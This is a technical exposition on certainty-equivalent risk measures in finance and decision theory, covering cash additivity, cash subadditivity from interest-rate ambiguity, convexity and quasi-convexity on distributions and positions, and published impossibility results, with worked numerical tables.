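Soo Hong Chew proposed weighted means of this kind in 1983 and used them to resolve the Allais paradox. Suppose the utilities of 0, 1 and 5 million are 0, 0.88 and 1, and an outcome of 0 gets twice the weight of the others. Lottery A then has a higher weighted utility than B (0.880 against 0.874), and D has a higher one than C (0.0526 against 0.0512), which matches the common choices.

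Fishburn's theory keeps part of the replacement axiom. If two lotteries both have the value y, each solves the equation at y, so every mixture of the two does as well. But replacing one with the other in a mixture with a third lottery of a different value can change the mixture's value, as happens in Allais's example. The theory is more flexible, but its user must justify a weight function as well as a utility function.

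### Adding cash additivity

For certainty equivalents, cash additivity means c(X + m) = c(X) + m. Alcantud and Bosi show that this is a condition on indifference alone. It holds exactly when adding the same sure amount to any two equally good positions leaves them equally good. Preserving indifference is enough because X is as good as c(X), so X + m is as good as c(X) + m, which is a sure amount and therefore the certainty equivalent of X + m.

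Very few transforms pass this test. Let fₘ(x) = f(x + m) be the transform of someone who already holds m in cash. The certainty equivalent under fₘ is c(X + m) − m, and cash additivity makes this equal to c(X) for every X. So f and fₘ give the same certainty equivalents. Two transforms can do so only if they differ in level and unit, and hence

f(x + m) = a(m)f(x) + b(m), with a(m) > 0.

Since the level of f is arbitrary, we can set f(0) = 0. Putting x = 0 in the equation gives b(m) = f(m). The left-hand side doesn't change when x and m trade places, so the right-hand side can't change either:

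a(m)f(x) + f(m) = a(x)f(m) + f(x),

which rearranges to f(x)(a(m) − 1) = f(m)(a(x) − 1).

If a(m) = 1 for every m, the original equation becomes f(x + m) = f(x) + f(m). Its only continuous solutions are straight lines through the origin.

Otherwise, a(m) ≠ 1 for some m, and the rearranged equation gives f(x) = k(a(x) − 1) for a nonzero constant k. Substituting this into the original equation leaves a(x + m) = a(x)a(m), whose continuous positive solutions are a(x) = exp(−γx). So f(x) = k(exp(−γx) − 1), which is an exponential, shifted and rescaled. The argument doesn't assume that f is differentiable. Kupper and Schachermayer credit the result to Nagumo and de Finetti, and to Hans Gerber's later work on insurance premiums.

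The sign of γ determines the attitude to risk. The last column gives the risk of winning or losing 1 with equal chance.

| Attitude | f(x) | Risk measure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse, γ > 0 | exp(−γx) | (1/γ) ln E[exp(−γX)] | 0.434 for γ = 1 |
| Risk-neutral, γ = 0 | −x | −E[X] | 0 |
| Risk-seeking, γ < 0 | −exp(−γx) | (1/γ) ln E[exp(−γX)] | −0.434 for γ = −1 |

Only the risk-averse solution has a lower bound, so the other two work only for positions with limited gains and losses.

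All three have constant absolute risk aversion, so the holder's wealth doesn't affect the risk of a position. With the exponential and γ = 0.01, an even chance of winning or losing 50 has a risk of about 12.0 at any level of wealth, whereas under logarithmic utility the risk would depend on wealth. Constant absolute risk aversion is an implausible description of how people behave, but it can be an advantage for a supervisor because the capital requirement for a position doesn't depend on how much cash the bank already has.

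Coherent risk measures, the class that Artzner and colleagues introduced, also scale with the position, so doubling a position doubles its risk. Bäuerle and Rieder note that the only certainty equivalents with this property are those of power and logarithmic utilities, which include linear utility as a special case. Of these, only linear utility also makes the measure cash-additive, so a certainty-equivalent measure with both properties must be minus the mean.

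Anyone who wants cash additivity together with some other utility function has to give up replacement. Aharon Ben-Tal and Marc Teboulle's optimized certainty equivalent is a measure of this kind. A person with an uncertain future income X withdraws a sure amount η today and values the rest by its expected utility, choosing η to make the total as large as possible:

max over η of { η + E[u(X − η)] }.

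If X rises by m, the person can withdraw m more and leave the rest unchanged, so the value rises by m for any u. A sure amount is valued at itself if u(0) = 0 and u(x) never exceeds x. *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (2026) derives the family from its own axioms.

The negative of the Average Value at Risk belongs to this family but violates replacement. Mixing a sure 0 with a lottery of the same risk can raise the risk, as in the earlier example, whereas mixing the sure 0 with itself leaves the risk unchanged.

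The exponential also appears when people don't know the probabilities. Laeven and Stadje (2011), in *Entropy Coherent and Entropy Convex Measures of Risk*, study decision makers who consider several probability models and judge each position by the least favourable one. If their certainty equivalents are cash-additive, the resulting risk measure is the highest entropic risk across the models, which Laeven and Stadje call an entropy coherent measure.

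### Uncertain interest rates and cash subadditivity

*Cash Sub-additive Risk Measures and Interest Rate Ambiguity* derives its weaker alternative to cash additivity from the time value of money. Let D be the discount factor, today's value of one unit of money at the end of the period, which lies between 0 and 1. A supervisor who applies a cash-additive measure ρ to the discounted position requires capital of R(X) = ρ(DX) today. An additional sure payment m ≥ 0 at the end is worth only Dm today, so

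R(X + m) = ρ(DX + Dm) ≥ ρ(DX + m) = R(X) − m.

The resulting inequality, R(X + m) ≥ R(X) − m for m ≥ 0, is cash subadditivity.

The discount factor may itself be uncertain. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point to zero-coupon bonds, which make a single payment at maturity, so their market price shows what future money is worth today. If these bonds are hard to trade or may default, their price no longer gives a reliable discount factor.

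Suppose a supervisor knows only that D lies between 0.90 and 0.98 and assumes the worst. The supervisor then counts gains at 0.90 of their amount and losses at 0.98. If ρ is minus the mean, a fair coin toss that pays 100 or −100 requires capital of 4. Adding a sure 50 lowers the requirement to −43, a drop of 47.

Robert Jarrow proposed a measure of insolvency risk that is also cash-subadditive. It is a firm's discounted average shortfall, counting every positive outcome as zero. Once the firm can pay its debts in every state, more cash does not change the measure.

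Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cash-subadditive risk measures without quasi-convexity*, show that for a monotone measure the axiom is equivalent to a limit on sensitivity. If two positions differ by at most some amount in every state, their risks differ by at most that amount. This holds because adding the amount to either position makes it at least as good as the other.

But interest-rate risk doesn't always lead to cash subadditivity. *Beyond cash-additive risk measures* (2012) considers capital that a firm must invest in a bond. The axiom always holds if the bond can default only on its interest, but it can fail if the bond may repay less than the firm invested, because a sure 100 at maturity can then replace more than 100 of capital today. When acceptability depends on Tail Value at Risk (another name for Average Value at Risk), the axiom fails whenever the probability of losing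 invested capital exceeds the level of the measure.

For certainty-equivalent measures with a smooth utility function, the axiom comes down to how risk aversion changes with wealth. Since ρ = −c, cash subadditivity means

c(X + m) − m ≤ c(X) for every X and every m ≥ 0.

The left-hand side is the certainty equivalent of X under the utility function u(x + m), whose coefficient of absolute risk aversion at x is A(x + m). Comparing transforms by their coefficients shows that the inequality holds for every X exactly when A(x + m) ≥ A(x) for all x. A certainty-equivalent measure is therefore cash-subadditive if and only if absolute risk aversion never falls as wealth rises.

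The logistic measure is cash subadditive because its coefficient of absolute risk aversion, tanh(x/2), increases with wealth, but the square-root measure is not, because its coefficient, 1/(2x), decreases. Economists usually assume that absolute risk aversion falls with wealth, since rich people tend to pay less than poor people to get rid of the same risk. Cash subadditivity rules out every utility function with this property. The exponential is the boundary case that it still allows, because its coefficient is constant.

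The argument from interest rates gives no reason to think that people become more risk-averse as they grow richer. It conflicts with constancy instead. With a discount factor of 0.9, a sure 100 at the end of the period has R = −90, whereas any certainty-equivalent measure gives it a risk of −100. Discounting first and then applying the entropic measure avoids the problem:

R(X) = (1/γ) ln E[exp(−γDX)].

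This measure is cash-subadditive and keeps risk aversion constant in discounted money. But if D is random, R depends on how interest rates move with X, so the distribution of X alone no longer determines the risk.

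## Mixing distributions: always quasi-convex, rarely convex

If a coin toss decides which of two lotteries somebody plays, the certainty-equivalent risk of the whole never exceeds the larger of the two risks. The proof turns a bound on the risk into a bound on the average penalty. A risk of at most c means that f⁻¹(∫ f dP) ≥ −c, and applying the decreasing function f to both sides gives

Φ_f(P) ≤ c exactly when ∫ f dP ≤ f(−c).

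So P has risk at most c when its average penalty is no higher than the penalty for losing c for certain. This condition is linear in P, because average penalties mix in proportion:

∫ f d(λP + (1−λ)Q) = λ∫ f dP + (1−λ)∫ f dQ.

If P and Q both have risk at most c, their average penalties are both at most f(−c). The mixture's average penalty is a weighted average of these two, so it is also at most f(−c), and the mixture has risk at most c. Setting c equal to the larger of the two risks gives quasi-convexity; if that risk is infinite, the bound is trivial. The proof does not depend on the curvature of f.

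With the inequalities reversed, the same steps show that the risk of a mixture never falls below the smaller of the two risks. The risk of a mixture therefore lies between the risks of its parts, and if P and Q have the same risk, every mixture of them has that risk too. Decision theorists call this property betweenness. According to Wang and Wu, it first appeared in the literature in 1986 as a weaker substitute for the independence axiom. Fishburn's implicit means, for example, satisfy betweenness but can violate independence.

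Many other measures don't satisfy betweenness. Wang and Wu study "dual utilities", which reweight the probabilities of the ranked outcomes but leave the outcomes unchanged. Average Value at Risk is minus a dual utility. Wang and Wu show that only three kinds of dual utility satisfy betweenness: the mean, the quantiles (on which Value at Risk is based) and weighted averages of the best and worst outcomes.

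### When the measure is convex

Betweenness doesn't determine where the mixture's risk lies between the two original risks. For example, with the exponential f(x) = exp(−x), we can mix a sure 0, which has risk 0, with a sure loss of 2, which has risk 2.

| Chance of losing 2 | Risk of the mixture | Weighted average of the risks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.494 | 0.2 |
| 25% | 0.954 | 0.5 |
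| 50% | 1.434 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.756 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 1.910 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 2 | 2 |

Every true mixture has more risk than the weighted average of its components' risks, so the measure isn't convex on distributions. The first 10 per cent chance of the loss adds about 0.49 to the risk, and the last 10 per cent adds only 0.09.

The general rule for lotteries with limited gains and losses takes only a few steps. Let p and q be the certainty equivalents of P and Q. By the replacement property, mixing P and Q carries the same risk as a toss that pays p with probability λ and q otherwise. Convexity requires this risk to be at most −(λp + (1−λ)q), which means that the toss must be at least as good as receiving its mean for certain. In terms of penalties, the requirement is

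λf(p) + (1−λ)f(q) ≤ f(λp + (1−λ)q).

Since p and q can be any two amounts, the inequality holds for all mixtures, making Φ_f convex on distributions, exactly when f is concave. The reverse inequality holds for all mixtures, making Φ_f concave on distributions, exactly when f is convex. So Φ_f is convex on distributions exactly when a decision-maker who uses it never prefers the mean of a gamble to the gamble itself, and concave exactly when the decision-maker is risk-averse.

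The risk-seeking exponential f(x) = −exp(x) is concave, and under it the equal mixture of 0 and −2 has a risk of 0.566, below the average of 1. The logistic transform is neither concave nor convex. As calculated earlier, its risk for a fair toss is below the average when the outcomes are 0 and −2 and above it when they are 0 and 2. Only a straight line is both concave and convex, so expected loss, with f(x) = −x, is the only certainty-equivalent measure for which a mixture's risk always equals the weighted average of the individual risks.

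No concave f has the lower bound that the recipe of Frittelli and colleagues requires. Take two amounts a < b. Beyond b, a concave f lies on or below the straight line through its values at a and b. Since f(b) < f(a), that line falls without limit, and so does f. Every measure built by the recipe therefore violates convexity for some pair of sure amounts.

The violation of convexity comes from expressing risk in money. The average penalty ∫ f dP ranks lotteries as Φ_f does, and it is linear in P, hence both convex and concave. Converting it to money with −f⁻¹ preserves the ranking, but the conversion is generally nonlinear and need not preserve convexity. A proof that convexity is impossible must therefore assume something about the monetary scale, such as that a sure gain of n has risk −n.

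### Two published impossibility proofs

The proof that Frittelli and colleagues give doesn't use the curvature of f. It rests on the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, a standard result of convex analysis. Suppose that Φ is convex and lower semicontinuous on the set of all lotteries, and not infinite everywhere. By the theorem, Φ is then the supremum of a family of functions of the form

P ↦ ∫ g dP − k,

where g is continuous and bounded and k is a constant. Each of these functions lies on or below Φ. But ∫ g dP − k can't fall below the greatest lower bound of g minus k, so Φ can't fall below that number either. A certainty-equivalent measure has no such floor, because a sure gain of n has risk −n for every n. Since Φ_f is lower semicontinuous, it can't be convex.

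The contradiction can also be shown without the theorem. Consider a lottery that pays n² with probability 1/n and otherwise nothing. It mixes a sure 0 with a sure n², so convexity would limit its risk to −n² · 1/n = −n. As n grows, the chance of winning vanishes and the lotteries converge to a sure 0. Lower semicontinuity would then force the risk of a sure 0 below every number. For n = 100, the lottery gives a 1 per cent chance of 10,000, and convexity would require a risk of −100 or less, but the exponential measure with γ = 1 gives −0.01. When f is bounded below, even an enormous gain can reduce the penalty by only a limited amount, and a 1 per cent chance of that reduction lowers the risk very little.

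The same proof works for any lower semicontinuous measure that is cash-additive on lotteries and not infinite everywhere, because adding cash can lower the risk without limit. Frittelli and colleagues take this as a reason to ask for quasi-convexity instead of convexity.

Acciaio and Svindland reach a similar conclusion from different premises. They consider lotteries with a finite mean and assume that the measure gives every sure amount x the risk −x. They also assume that it respects the convex order, which ranks X as at least as risky as Y if E[c(X)] ≥ E[c(Y)] for every convex function c. By Jensen's inequality, every gamble is at least as risky in this order as its mean. The measure must therefore satisfy

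Φ(P) ≥ −(mean of P).

Now suppose that Φ is also convex on distributions. A lottery that pays x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities q₁, …, qₙ is a mixture of sure amounts, so convexity gives

Φ(P) ≤ q₁(−x₁) + … + qₙ(−xₙ) = −(mean of P).

The two bounds together leave only expected loss. A continuity assumption extends the result to lotteries with infinitely many outcomes.

This proof allows expected loss while the first rules it out, because the two use different notions of convergence. The lotteries that pay n² with probability 1/n have expected loss −n, yet they converge to a sure 0 in the sense that Frittelli and colleagues use, so expected loss isn't lower semicontinuous in that sense. Acciaio and Svindland require the average distance between the payoffs and their limit to go to zero. Under that stricter notion, the lotteries don't converge to 0, and expected loss is continuous.

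The risk-seeking exponential is convex for lotteries with bounded outcomes. This contradicts neither result, because the measure fails lower semicontinuity once arbitrarily large gains are possible and violates the convex order even when outcomes are bounded. The second proof seems more informative about practical cases, because it doesn't depend on extremely large gains. It traces the conflict to risk aversion, which penalizes mixing. But it doesn't cover Value at Risk, as the first proof does, because Value at Risk doesn't respect the convex order.

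Wang and Wu prove a third version, for positions with limited gains and losses. They assume that the measure is continuous and that adding a sure amount m to a position changes the measure by its value at m. If such a measure is convex both when positions are averaged and when distributions are mixed, it is a constant multiple of the mean. The result can fail without the assumption about sure amounts. For example, the larger of the average penalties under two convex penalty functions of the loss is convex in both senses and need not be linear, but it isn't in units of money.

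### Concave measures

The entropic measure is concave on distributions for every γ > 0, since it is the logarithm of an expression that is linear in P, divided by γ. Another formula shows the same thing in a way that extends to other measures:

(1/γ) ln E[exp(−γX)] = min over m of { m + (E[exp(−γ(X + m))] − 1)/γ }.

We can check this by setting the derivative with respect to m to zero, which gives exp(γm) = E[exp(−γX)]. The minimizing m is therefore the entropic risk itself, and the expression in braces then equals m. For any fixed m, that expression is an expected value, so it is linear in the mixing probability λ. The entropic risk is the minimum of these linear functions, so it is concave in λ.

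Changing the sign of any optimized certainty equivalent gives a minimum of the same kind, so all these measures, including Average Value at Risk, are concave on distributions. Acciaio and Svindland also list the mean–variance rule −E[X] + δ Var(X), with δ > 0, as a concave measure.

*On Concave Functions over Lotteries* (Corrao, Fudenberg and Levine, 2023) shows how general this form is. It considers lotteries over a compact set of outcomes, such as all amounts from −100 to 100. A function of these lotteries is concave and upper semicontinuous exactly when it is the infimum (greatest lower bound) of a family of expected values of continuous functions. Upper semicontinuity means that if lotteries with values of at least k converge to P, then P has a value of at least k.

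The family may have no member that attains the infimum. Corrao and colleagues construct a concave, continuous function on lotteries over three outcomes for which no member attains it at certain lotteries that give one outcome zero probability. Their example refutes earlier theorems by Mark Machina and Fabio Maccheroni under which a minimum always exists. In the entropic formula, the best m exists whenever the risk is finite, so the infimum is attained.

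Acciaio and Svindland prove that some coherent risk measures are not concave, and a small example shows how. In it, the risk is the larger of two numbers: the average loss over the worst half of the probability, and the midpoint between the mean loss and the largest possible loss. Both numbers are coherent measures, and so is their maximum. The example uses lotteries that either lose 1 or break even.

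| Chance of losing 1 | Worst-half average | Midpoint | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The third lottery is the equal mixture of the other two. Its risk of 0.65 is below their average risk of 0.775, so the measure isn't concave. The measure is the larger of two numbers that are each concave, and the maximum of concave functions need not be concave.

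### What to require of a coin toss

These results don't settle which property a supervisor should want. Weber (2006), in *Distribution‐Invariant Risk Measures, Information, and Dynamic Consistency*, considers law-invariant measures under which the acceptable lotteries and the unacceptable lotteries each form a convex set, so a toss between two lotteries of one kind gives another of the same kind. Weber finds that such measures are closely related to utility-based shortfall risk, the smallest amount of cash that brings a position's average penalty down to a fixed limit.

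If the limit is f(0), shortfall risk and Φ_f accept the same lotteries, namely those with an average penalty of at most f(0), but they can differ on how much cash the other lotteries need. Under the logistic penalty, a fair toss between 0 and −2 has Φ_f = 0.802, but adding 0.802 in cash leaves it unacceptable. Its shortfall risk is 1, because adding 1 turns it into a toss between 1 and −1, whose average penalty is exactly f(0). Under the exponential penalty, the two measures are equal because Φ_f is cash-additive.

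Frittelli and colleagues' compound-lottery argument for quasi-convexity covers only the acceptable lotteries. Their extension of Value at Risk illustrates what can happen to the unacceptable ones. It replaces the fixed 5 per cent limit with one that depends on the size of the loss. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent for losses above 100 and 5 per cent for smaller ones. The risk is the largest loss for which the probability of losing at least that much exceeds the limit for that loss.

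A lottery that loses 200 with probability 1.5 per cent then has risk 200, and one that loses 50 with probability 6 per cent has risk 50. An equal mixture loses 200 with probability 0.75 per cent and 50 with probability 3 per cent. Both probabilities are within their limits, so the mixture has risk 0. A bank could therefore make two unacceptable positions acceptable by tossing a coin to choose between them. Frittelli and colleagues prove that the measure is quasi-convex, but it lacks the other half of betweenness. Certainty-equivalent measures have both halves, so they rule out this manoeuvre.

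Ordinary Value at Risk is also both quasi-convex and quasi-concave in P. It is at most c exactly when the probability of losing more than c is at most 5 per cent, and this condition is again linear in P. That probability is the expected value of a penalty that is 1 for losing more than c and 0 otherwise. But this penalty function changes with c, while Φ_f uses the same f at every level.

Value at Risk isn't quasi-convex on positions. In the earlier example of two rare losses, Value at Risk was 50 for holding half of each asset and 0 for a coin toss between them. Yet every risk-averse expected-utility maximizer likes holding half of each at least as much as the toss, and the entropic measure with γ = 0.01 is 5.06 for holding half of each and 6.65 for the toss. Acciaio and Svindland show that any measure that is quasi-convex on distributions but not on positions must produce such reversals.

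They conclude that concavity would probably be a better requirement than quasi-convexity, because the coin adds a risk of its own. They also point out that a measure can have both properties. The next table shows which measures have each.

| Measure | Mixture never above the larger risk | Mixture never below the weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, γ > 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Worst case | Yes | Yes |
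| Average Value at Risk | No | Yes |
| Value at Risk | Yes | No |
| Logistic | Yes | No |

A simple example shows the failure in the last column for Value at Risk. An 8 per cent chance of losing 100 has risk 100, and a certain outcome of 0 has risk 0, but their equal mixture has only a 4 per cent chance of the loss, so its risk is 0.

The dispute matters for measures that have only one of the two properties. A risk-averse certainty equivalent has both, so a supervisor who chooses such a measure doesn't have to settle it. Concavity is also the easier property to defend for capital requirements, because a bank that randomizes between two positions has not diversified.

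### Testing choices for convexity

Economists call a preference convex if mixing a lottery with one that is at least as good never gives something worse than the original lottery. When a risk measure represents the preference, with lower risk being better, this property is quasi-convexity on distributions. Whether people's preferences have it is an empirical question, and Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, develop a test that needs only a record of choices.

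Their test checks whether each finite set of lotteries contains one that could be the worst. Under a convex preference, every mixture of the lotteries in the set is at least as good as the worst of them. So is anything the person has chosen over one of those mixtures, and any further mixture of such lotteries. The person's choices must therefore never rank the worst lottery strictly above anything in this enlarged collection, and a set passes if at least one of its lotteries meets this condition. Quah and Tang prove that the choices fit some convex preference exactly when every finite set passes. They also give an algorithm that avoids checking all the subsets of the lotteries in the data.

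The test becomes stricter if the preference must also respect second-order stochastic dominance, which ranks one lottery above a different one if every risk-averse expected-utility maximizer likes it at least as well. Suppose someone turns down a fair toss between 25 and 75 twice, once for a sure 45 and once for a fair toss between 0 and 110. Either choice alone is compatible with risk aversion, because the rejected toss dominates neither alternative.

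Tossing a coin to decide between the two chosen lotteries gives a mixture that pays 45 with probability ½, and 0 or 110 with probability ¼ each. Convexity implies that this mixture is better than the toss between 25 and 75. But both have a mean of 50 and the mixture is more spread out, so second-order dominance ranks the mixture lower. Therefore no convex preference that respects second-order dominance fits the two choices.

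Quah and Tang apply the test to an experiment by Carlos Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, in which 103 subjects faced 37 pairs of lotteries. For each pair, subjects chose among the two lotteries and three mixtures of them, with weights of 25, 50 and 75 per cent. If the preference only has to respect first-order dominance, 100 subjects pass, and the same 100 pass when it must also be convex. The other three pass once one choice is dropped as a possible mistake. The results for second-order dominance are different:

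| Choices dropped, at most | Subjects who pass | Subjects who pass with convexity added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 19 |
| 1 | 46 | 34 |
| 2 | 72 | 57 |
| 3 | 82 | 74 |
| 4 | 92 | 80 |

Any certainty-equivalent measure with a strictly convex f, including the entropic one, represents a preference that is convex and respects second-order dominance. So no such measure fits all the choices of the 84 subjects who fail the combined test of these two properties when no choices are dropped. Of these subjects, 83 fail on second-order dominance alone, so most of the failures aren't about mixing. Convexity excludes more people once a few mistakes are allowed. For example, with one choice dropped, 46 subjects pass the dominance test, but 12 of them fail when convexity is also required.

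Passing the test is weaker support for certainty equivalents, because the test allows people to prefer a mixture to both of its parts. Quah and Tang cite experiments suggesting that some people do want to randomize in this way. Certainty equivalents can't represent that preference for any f, because betweenness means that one of the two lotteries is always at least as good as the mixture.

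## Averaging positions: when diversification lowers the risk

Under the logistic measure, holding half of each of two positions can be riskier than holding either one alone, although a coin toss between them is never riskier than the riskier of the two. For example, suppose one position pays (−4, 0) in two equally likely states and another pays (0, −4). Each has a logistic risk of 1.051. Holding half of each is a perfect hedge that pays −2 for certain, but its risk is 2, higher than that of either position.

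A certainty-equivalent measure ρ_f avoids such reversals, meaning that it is quasi-convex on positions, if and only if f is convex. This condition holds exactly when the matching utility function is concave.

Suppose first that f is convex and that X and Y both have risk at most c. Their average penalties are then at most f(−c). In every state, convexity gives

f(λX + (1−λ)Y) ≤ λf(X) + (1−λ)f(Y).

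Taking expectations shows that the average penalty of the combination is also at most f(−c), so the combination has risk at most c.

For the converse, take any two amounts a and b and toss a fair coin. X pays a on heads and b on tails, while Y pays b on heads and a on tails. Both have an average penalty of ½f(a) + ½f(b), and half of each pays (a + b)/2 for certain. Quasi-convexity therefore requires

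f((a + b)/2) ≤ ½f(a) + ½f(b),

and a continuous function that satisfies this for all a and b is convex. Wang and Yu use the same swap to prove their rearrangement test. For certainty equivalents, that test and quasi-convexity therefore come to the same thing, although in general neither implies the other.

The result holds even without the two equally likely events that the argument needs. For example, if there are only two states, with probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, the average penalty is 0.9f(x₁) + 0.1f(x₂), a sum of functions of separate variables. Gérard Debreu and Tjalling Koopmans proved in 1982 that if such a sum is quasi-convex and none of the functions is constant, at most one of them is not convex. Here both terms are positive multiples of f, so f must be convex. *Decomposable sums and their implications on naturally quasiconvex risk measures* (Ararat, Bilir and Mastrogiacomo,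 2022) extends the theorem to infinite sums and more general spaces.

The logistic measure can also penalize combinations without hedging. Each row below averages the position that pays (0, −4) with another position whose logistic risk is also 1.051.

| Other half | Risk of the combination |
|---|---|
| Position that pays (−4, 0) | 2 |
| Independent copy | 1.456 |
| Sure loss of 1.051 | 1.249 |

Combining the gamble with a sure loss raises the risk, even though a sure loss can't offset anything. Wakker and Yang (2019) prove in *A powerful tool for analyzing concave/convex utility and weighting functions* that, to show the utility function is concave under expected utility, it is enough to check positions that never move in opposite directions and find that averaging them never gives something worse than both. Their proof doesn't assume that utility is continuous.

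Wakker and Yang also point out that averaging can reveal risk aversion even when nobody knows the probabilities a person has in mind. Suppose someone is indifferent between winning 100 if it rains and winning 100 if it stays dry. Holding half of each bet pays 50 for certain, and a risk-averse person likes this at least as much as either bet. An observer can check this preference without knowing how likely the person thinks rain is, but would need that probability to compare a bet with its mean.

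### Diversification and risk aversion

For certainty equivalents, a preference for diversification is equivalent to preferring the mean of every gamble to the gamble itself. Outside expected utility, the two preferences are not always equivalent. He and colleagues call the preference for means weak risk aversion. Strong risk aversion means respecting the convex order, so adding noise that averages zero whatever the position pays never makes the position less risky.

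Their central theorem concerns exchangeable pairs, meaning pairs of positions whose joint distribution stays the same when the two are swapped. Under law invariance and a mild continuity condition, a person is strongly risk-averse exactly when they like averaging every such pair. One direction follows from Jensen's inequality, because the average of two positions with the same distribution is never more spread out than either.

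For the other direction, He and colleagues reuse the repeated averaging from their result on means, but apply it only to the noise Z. They average X + Z with X + Z′, where Z′ has the same distribution as Z for each value of X but is high when Z is low. Each round leaves X unchanged and at least halves the range of the noise, so in the limit X is at least as good as X + Z.

A preference for all averages is a stronger requirement than strong risk aversion. He and colleagues note that the smaller of two law-invariant, convex, cash-additive measures is always strongly risk-averse. One such measure is the average loss over the worst half of outcomes, by probability, or the midpoint between the mean loss and the largest loss, whichever is smaller. In the table, the loss of 4 occurs only in states where the other position also loses.

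| Position | Worst-half average | Midpoint | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 1 with probability 50% | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Loses 4 with probability 10% | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Half of each | 0.9 | 1.475 | 0.9 |

The combination has more risk than either part, so this strongly risk-averse measure isn't quasi-convex.

For a certainty-equivalent measure, weak risk aversion, strong risk aversion and a taste for diversification are equivalent, because each amounts to convexity of f. He and colleagues report, citing *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms*, that a taste for averaging positions that move in opposite directions is enough to make the utility function concave. They see this as a sign that expected utility treats diversification coarsely. A supervisor may want to reward hedges while staying neutral about combining positions that rise and fall together. Average Value at Risk does this,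 but the only certainty-equivalent measure that is neutral about combining such positions is expected loss, which doesn't reward hedges either.

### When the measure is convex

Convexity implies quasi-convexity, so f must be convex, but that isn't enough. The answer depends on the risk tolerance

t(x) = −f′(x)/f″(x),

which is the reciprocal of the coefficient of absolute risk aversion A(x). Páles and Pasteczka proved in 2018 that if f is twice continuously differentiable and its slope is never zero, the certainty equivalent is concave in exactly two cases. Either f is linear, or f″ is never zero and t is positive and concave. Since ρ_f is minus the certainty equivalent, these are the cases in which ρ_f is convex.

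Small gambles show where the condition comes from. Let a single coin toss decide both positions, with X = x ± a and Y = y ± b, and let heads be good for both. The approximation c ≈ m − ½A(m)s² gives risk premiums of about a²/(2t(x)) and b²/(2t(y)). The combination has mean z = λx + (1−λ)y and moves up or down by λa + (1−λ)b. Its mean is the weighted average of the two means, so convexity requires its risk premium to be at most the weighted average of the two premiums:

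(λa + (1−λ)b)²/t(z) ≤ λa²/t(x) + (1−λ)b²/t(y).

Now choose a and b in proportion to t(x) and t(y), so that the stakes are larger where tolerance is higher. The inequality then simplifies to

λt(x) + (1−λ)t(y) ≤ t(z),

which says that t is concave. Conversely, if t is positive and concave, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the condition on premiums holds for all a and b.

To cover large gambles, Páles and Pasteczka change variables from outcomes to penalties. If two outcomes have penalties v and w, their weighted average has the penalty

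F(v, w) = f(λf⁻¹(v) + (1−λ)f⁻¹(w)).

For a decreasing f, the measure is convex exactly when the average of F(v, w) over the states never exceeds F at the average penalties. By Jensen's inequality, this means F must be concave for every λ. Writing this condition with the second derivatives of F gives the same inequality as for small gambles, but now it is exact at every pair of outcomes.

The linear case needs separate treatment because its risk tolerance is infinite. If f″ is zero at a single outcome x, a small gamble there has no premium at this level of approximation. Averaging it with a sure amount y gives a small gamble around a point z between x and y. If the measure is convex, that gamble can't have a premium either. Because y is arbitrary, f″ is zero everywhere.

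Very few functions satisfy the condition on the whole line. A positive concave function there must be constant, because it lies on or below each of its tangents, and any tangent with a nonzero slope drops below zero on one side. If t = 1/γ everywhere, then f″ = −γf′, and f is exp(−γx) up to level and unit. The linear and risk-averse exponential transforms are therefore the only smooth ones that give a convex measure on all bounded positions.

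### A proof without derivatives

The conclusion also holds for transforms with kinks. Suppose that X always stays between −K and K. The certainty equivalent of X + m then lies between m − K and m + K, so

−K ≤ ρ_f(X + m) + m ≤ K for every m.

If ρ_f is convex on positions, then ρ_f(X + m) + m is a convex function of m. A nonconstant convex function grows without limit in at least one direction, but this one stays between −K and K, so it must be constant. Its value at m = 0 is ρ_f(X), and hence ρ_f(X + m) = ρ_f(X) − m. The measure is therefore cash-additive, which leaves only linear and exponential transforms. The risk-seeking exponential is excluded because the measure it gives isn't convex.

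The argument uses only monotonicity and the rule that a sure amount m has risk −m. So any measure that has these two properties and is convex on all bounded positions is cash-additive, whether or not it comes from a transform. El Karoui and Ravanelli's convex, cash-subadditive measures do not contradict this, because they can break the rule for sure amounts. Under them, a sure 100 at the end of the period can have risk −90.

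The penalty function f(x) = exp(−x) + exp(−2x) is convex, so its risk measure is quasi-convex on positions, but the measure is not convex. Suppose X wins or loses 1 with equal probability. The average penalty is cosh 1 + cosh 2 ≈ 5.305. The risk r satisfies f(−r) ≈ 5.305, which becomes w + w² ≈ 5.305 when w = exp(r), so w ≈ 1.857 and r = ln w ≈ 0.619. The next table gives the results of the same calculation after adding or removing cash.

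| Cash added, m | Risk of X + m | Risk plus m |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4.662 | 0.662 |
| −2 | 2.656 | 0.656 |
| 0 | 0.619 | 0.619 |
| 2 | −1.485 | 0.515 |
| 4 | −3.551 | 0.449 |

The position X − 2 is the equal average of X and X − 4. Its risk is 2.656, which exceeds the average of their risks, (0.619 + 4.662)/2 ≈ 2.640, so the measure is not convex. The last column would be constant under a cash-additive measure. Here it falls from about 0.663, the entropic risk of X with γ = 2, towards 0.434, the entropic risk with γ = 1, because exp(−2x) dominates the penalty after large losses and exp(−x) dominates it after large gains.

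The risk tolerance of this transform is

t(x) = ½ + ½/(1 + 4exp(−x)),

which rises from ½ to 1 in an S-shape. It bends upwards below ln 4 ≈ 1.386 and downwards above it. On positions that always pay more than 1.386, this measure is convex.

### Restricting the outcomes

Some published statements about the concavity of certainty equivalents seem to contradict each other. Bäuerle and Rieder report that a certainty equivalent is concave only for linear or exponential utility. Hennessy and Lapan (2006), in *On the Nature of Certainty Equivalent Functionals*, connect concavity with a risk tolerance that is concave in wealth, a condition that many other utilities meet. *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility* (2026) relies on the concavity of power certainty equivalents.

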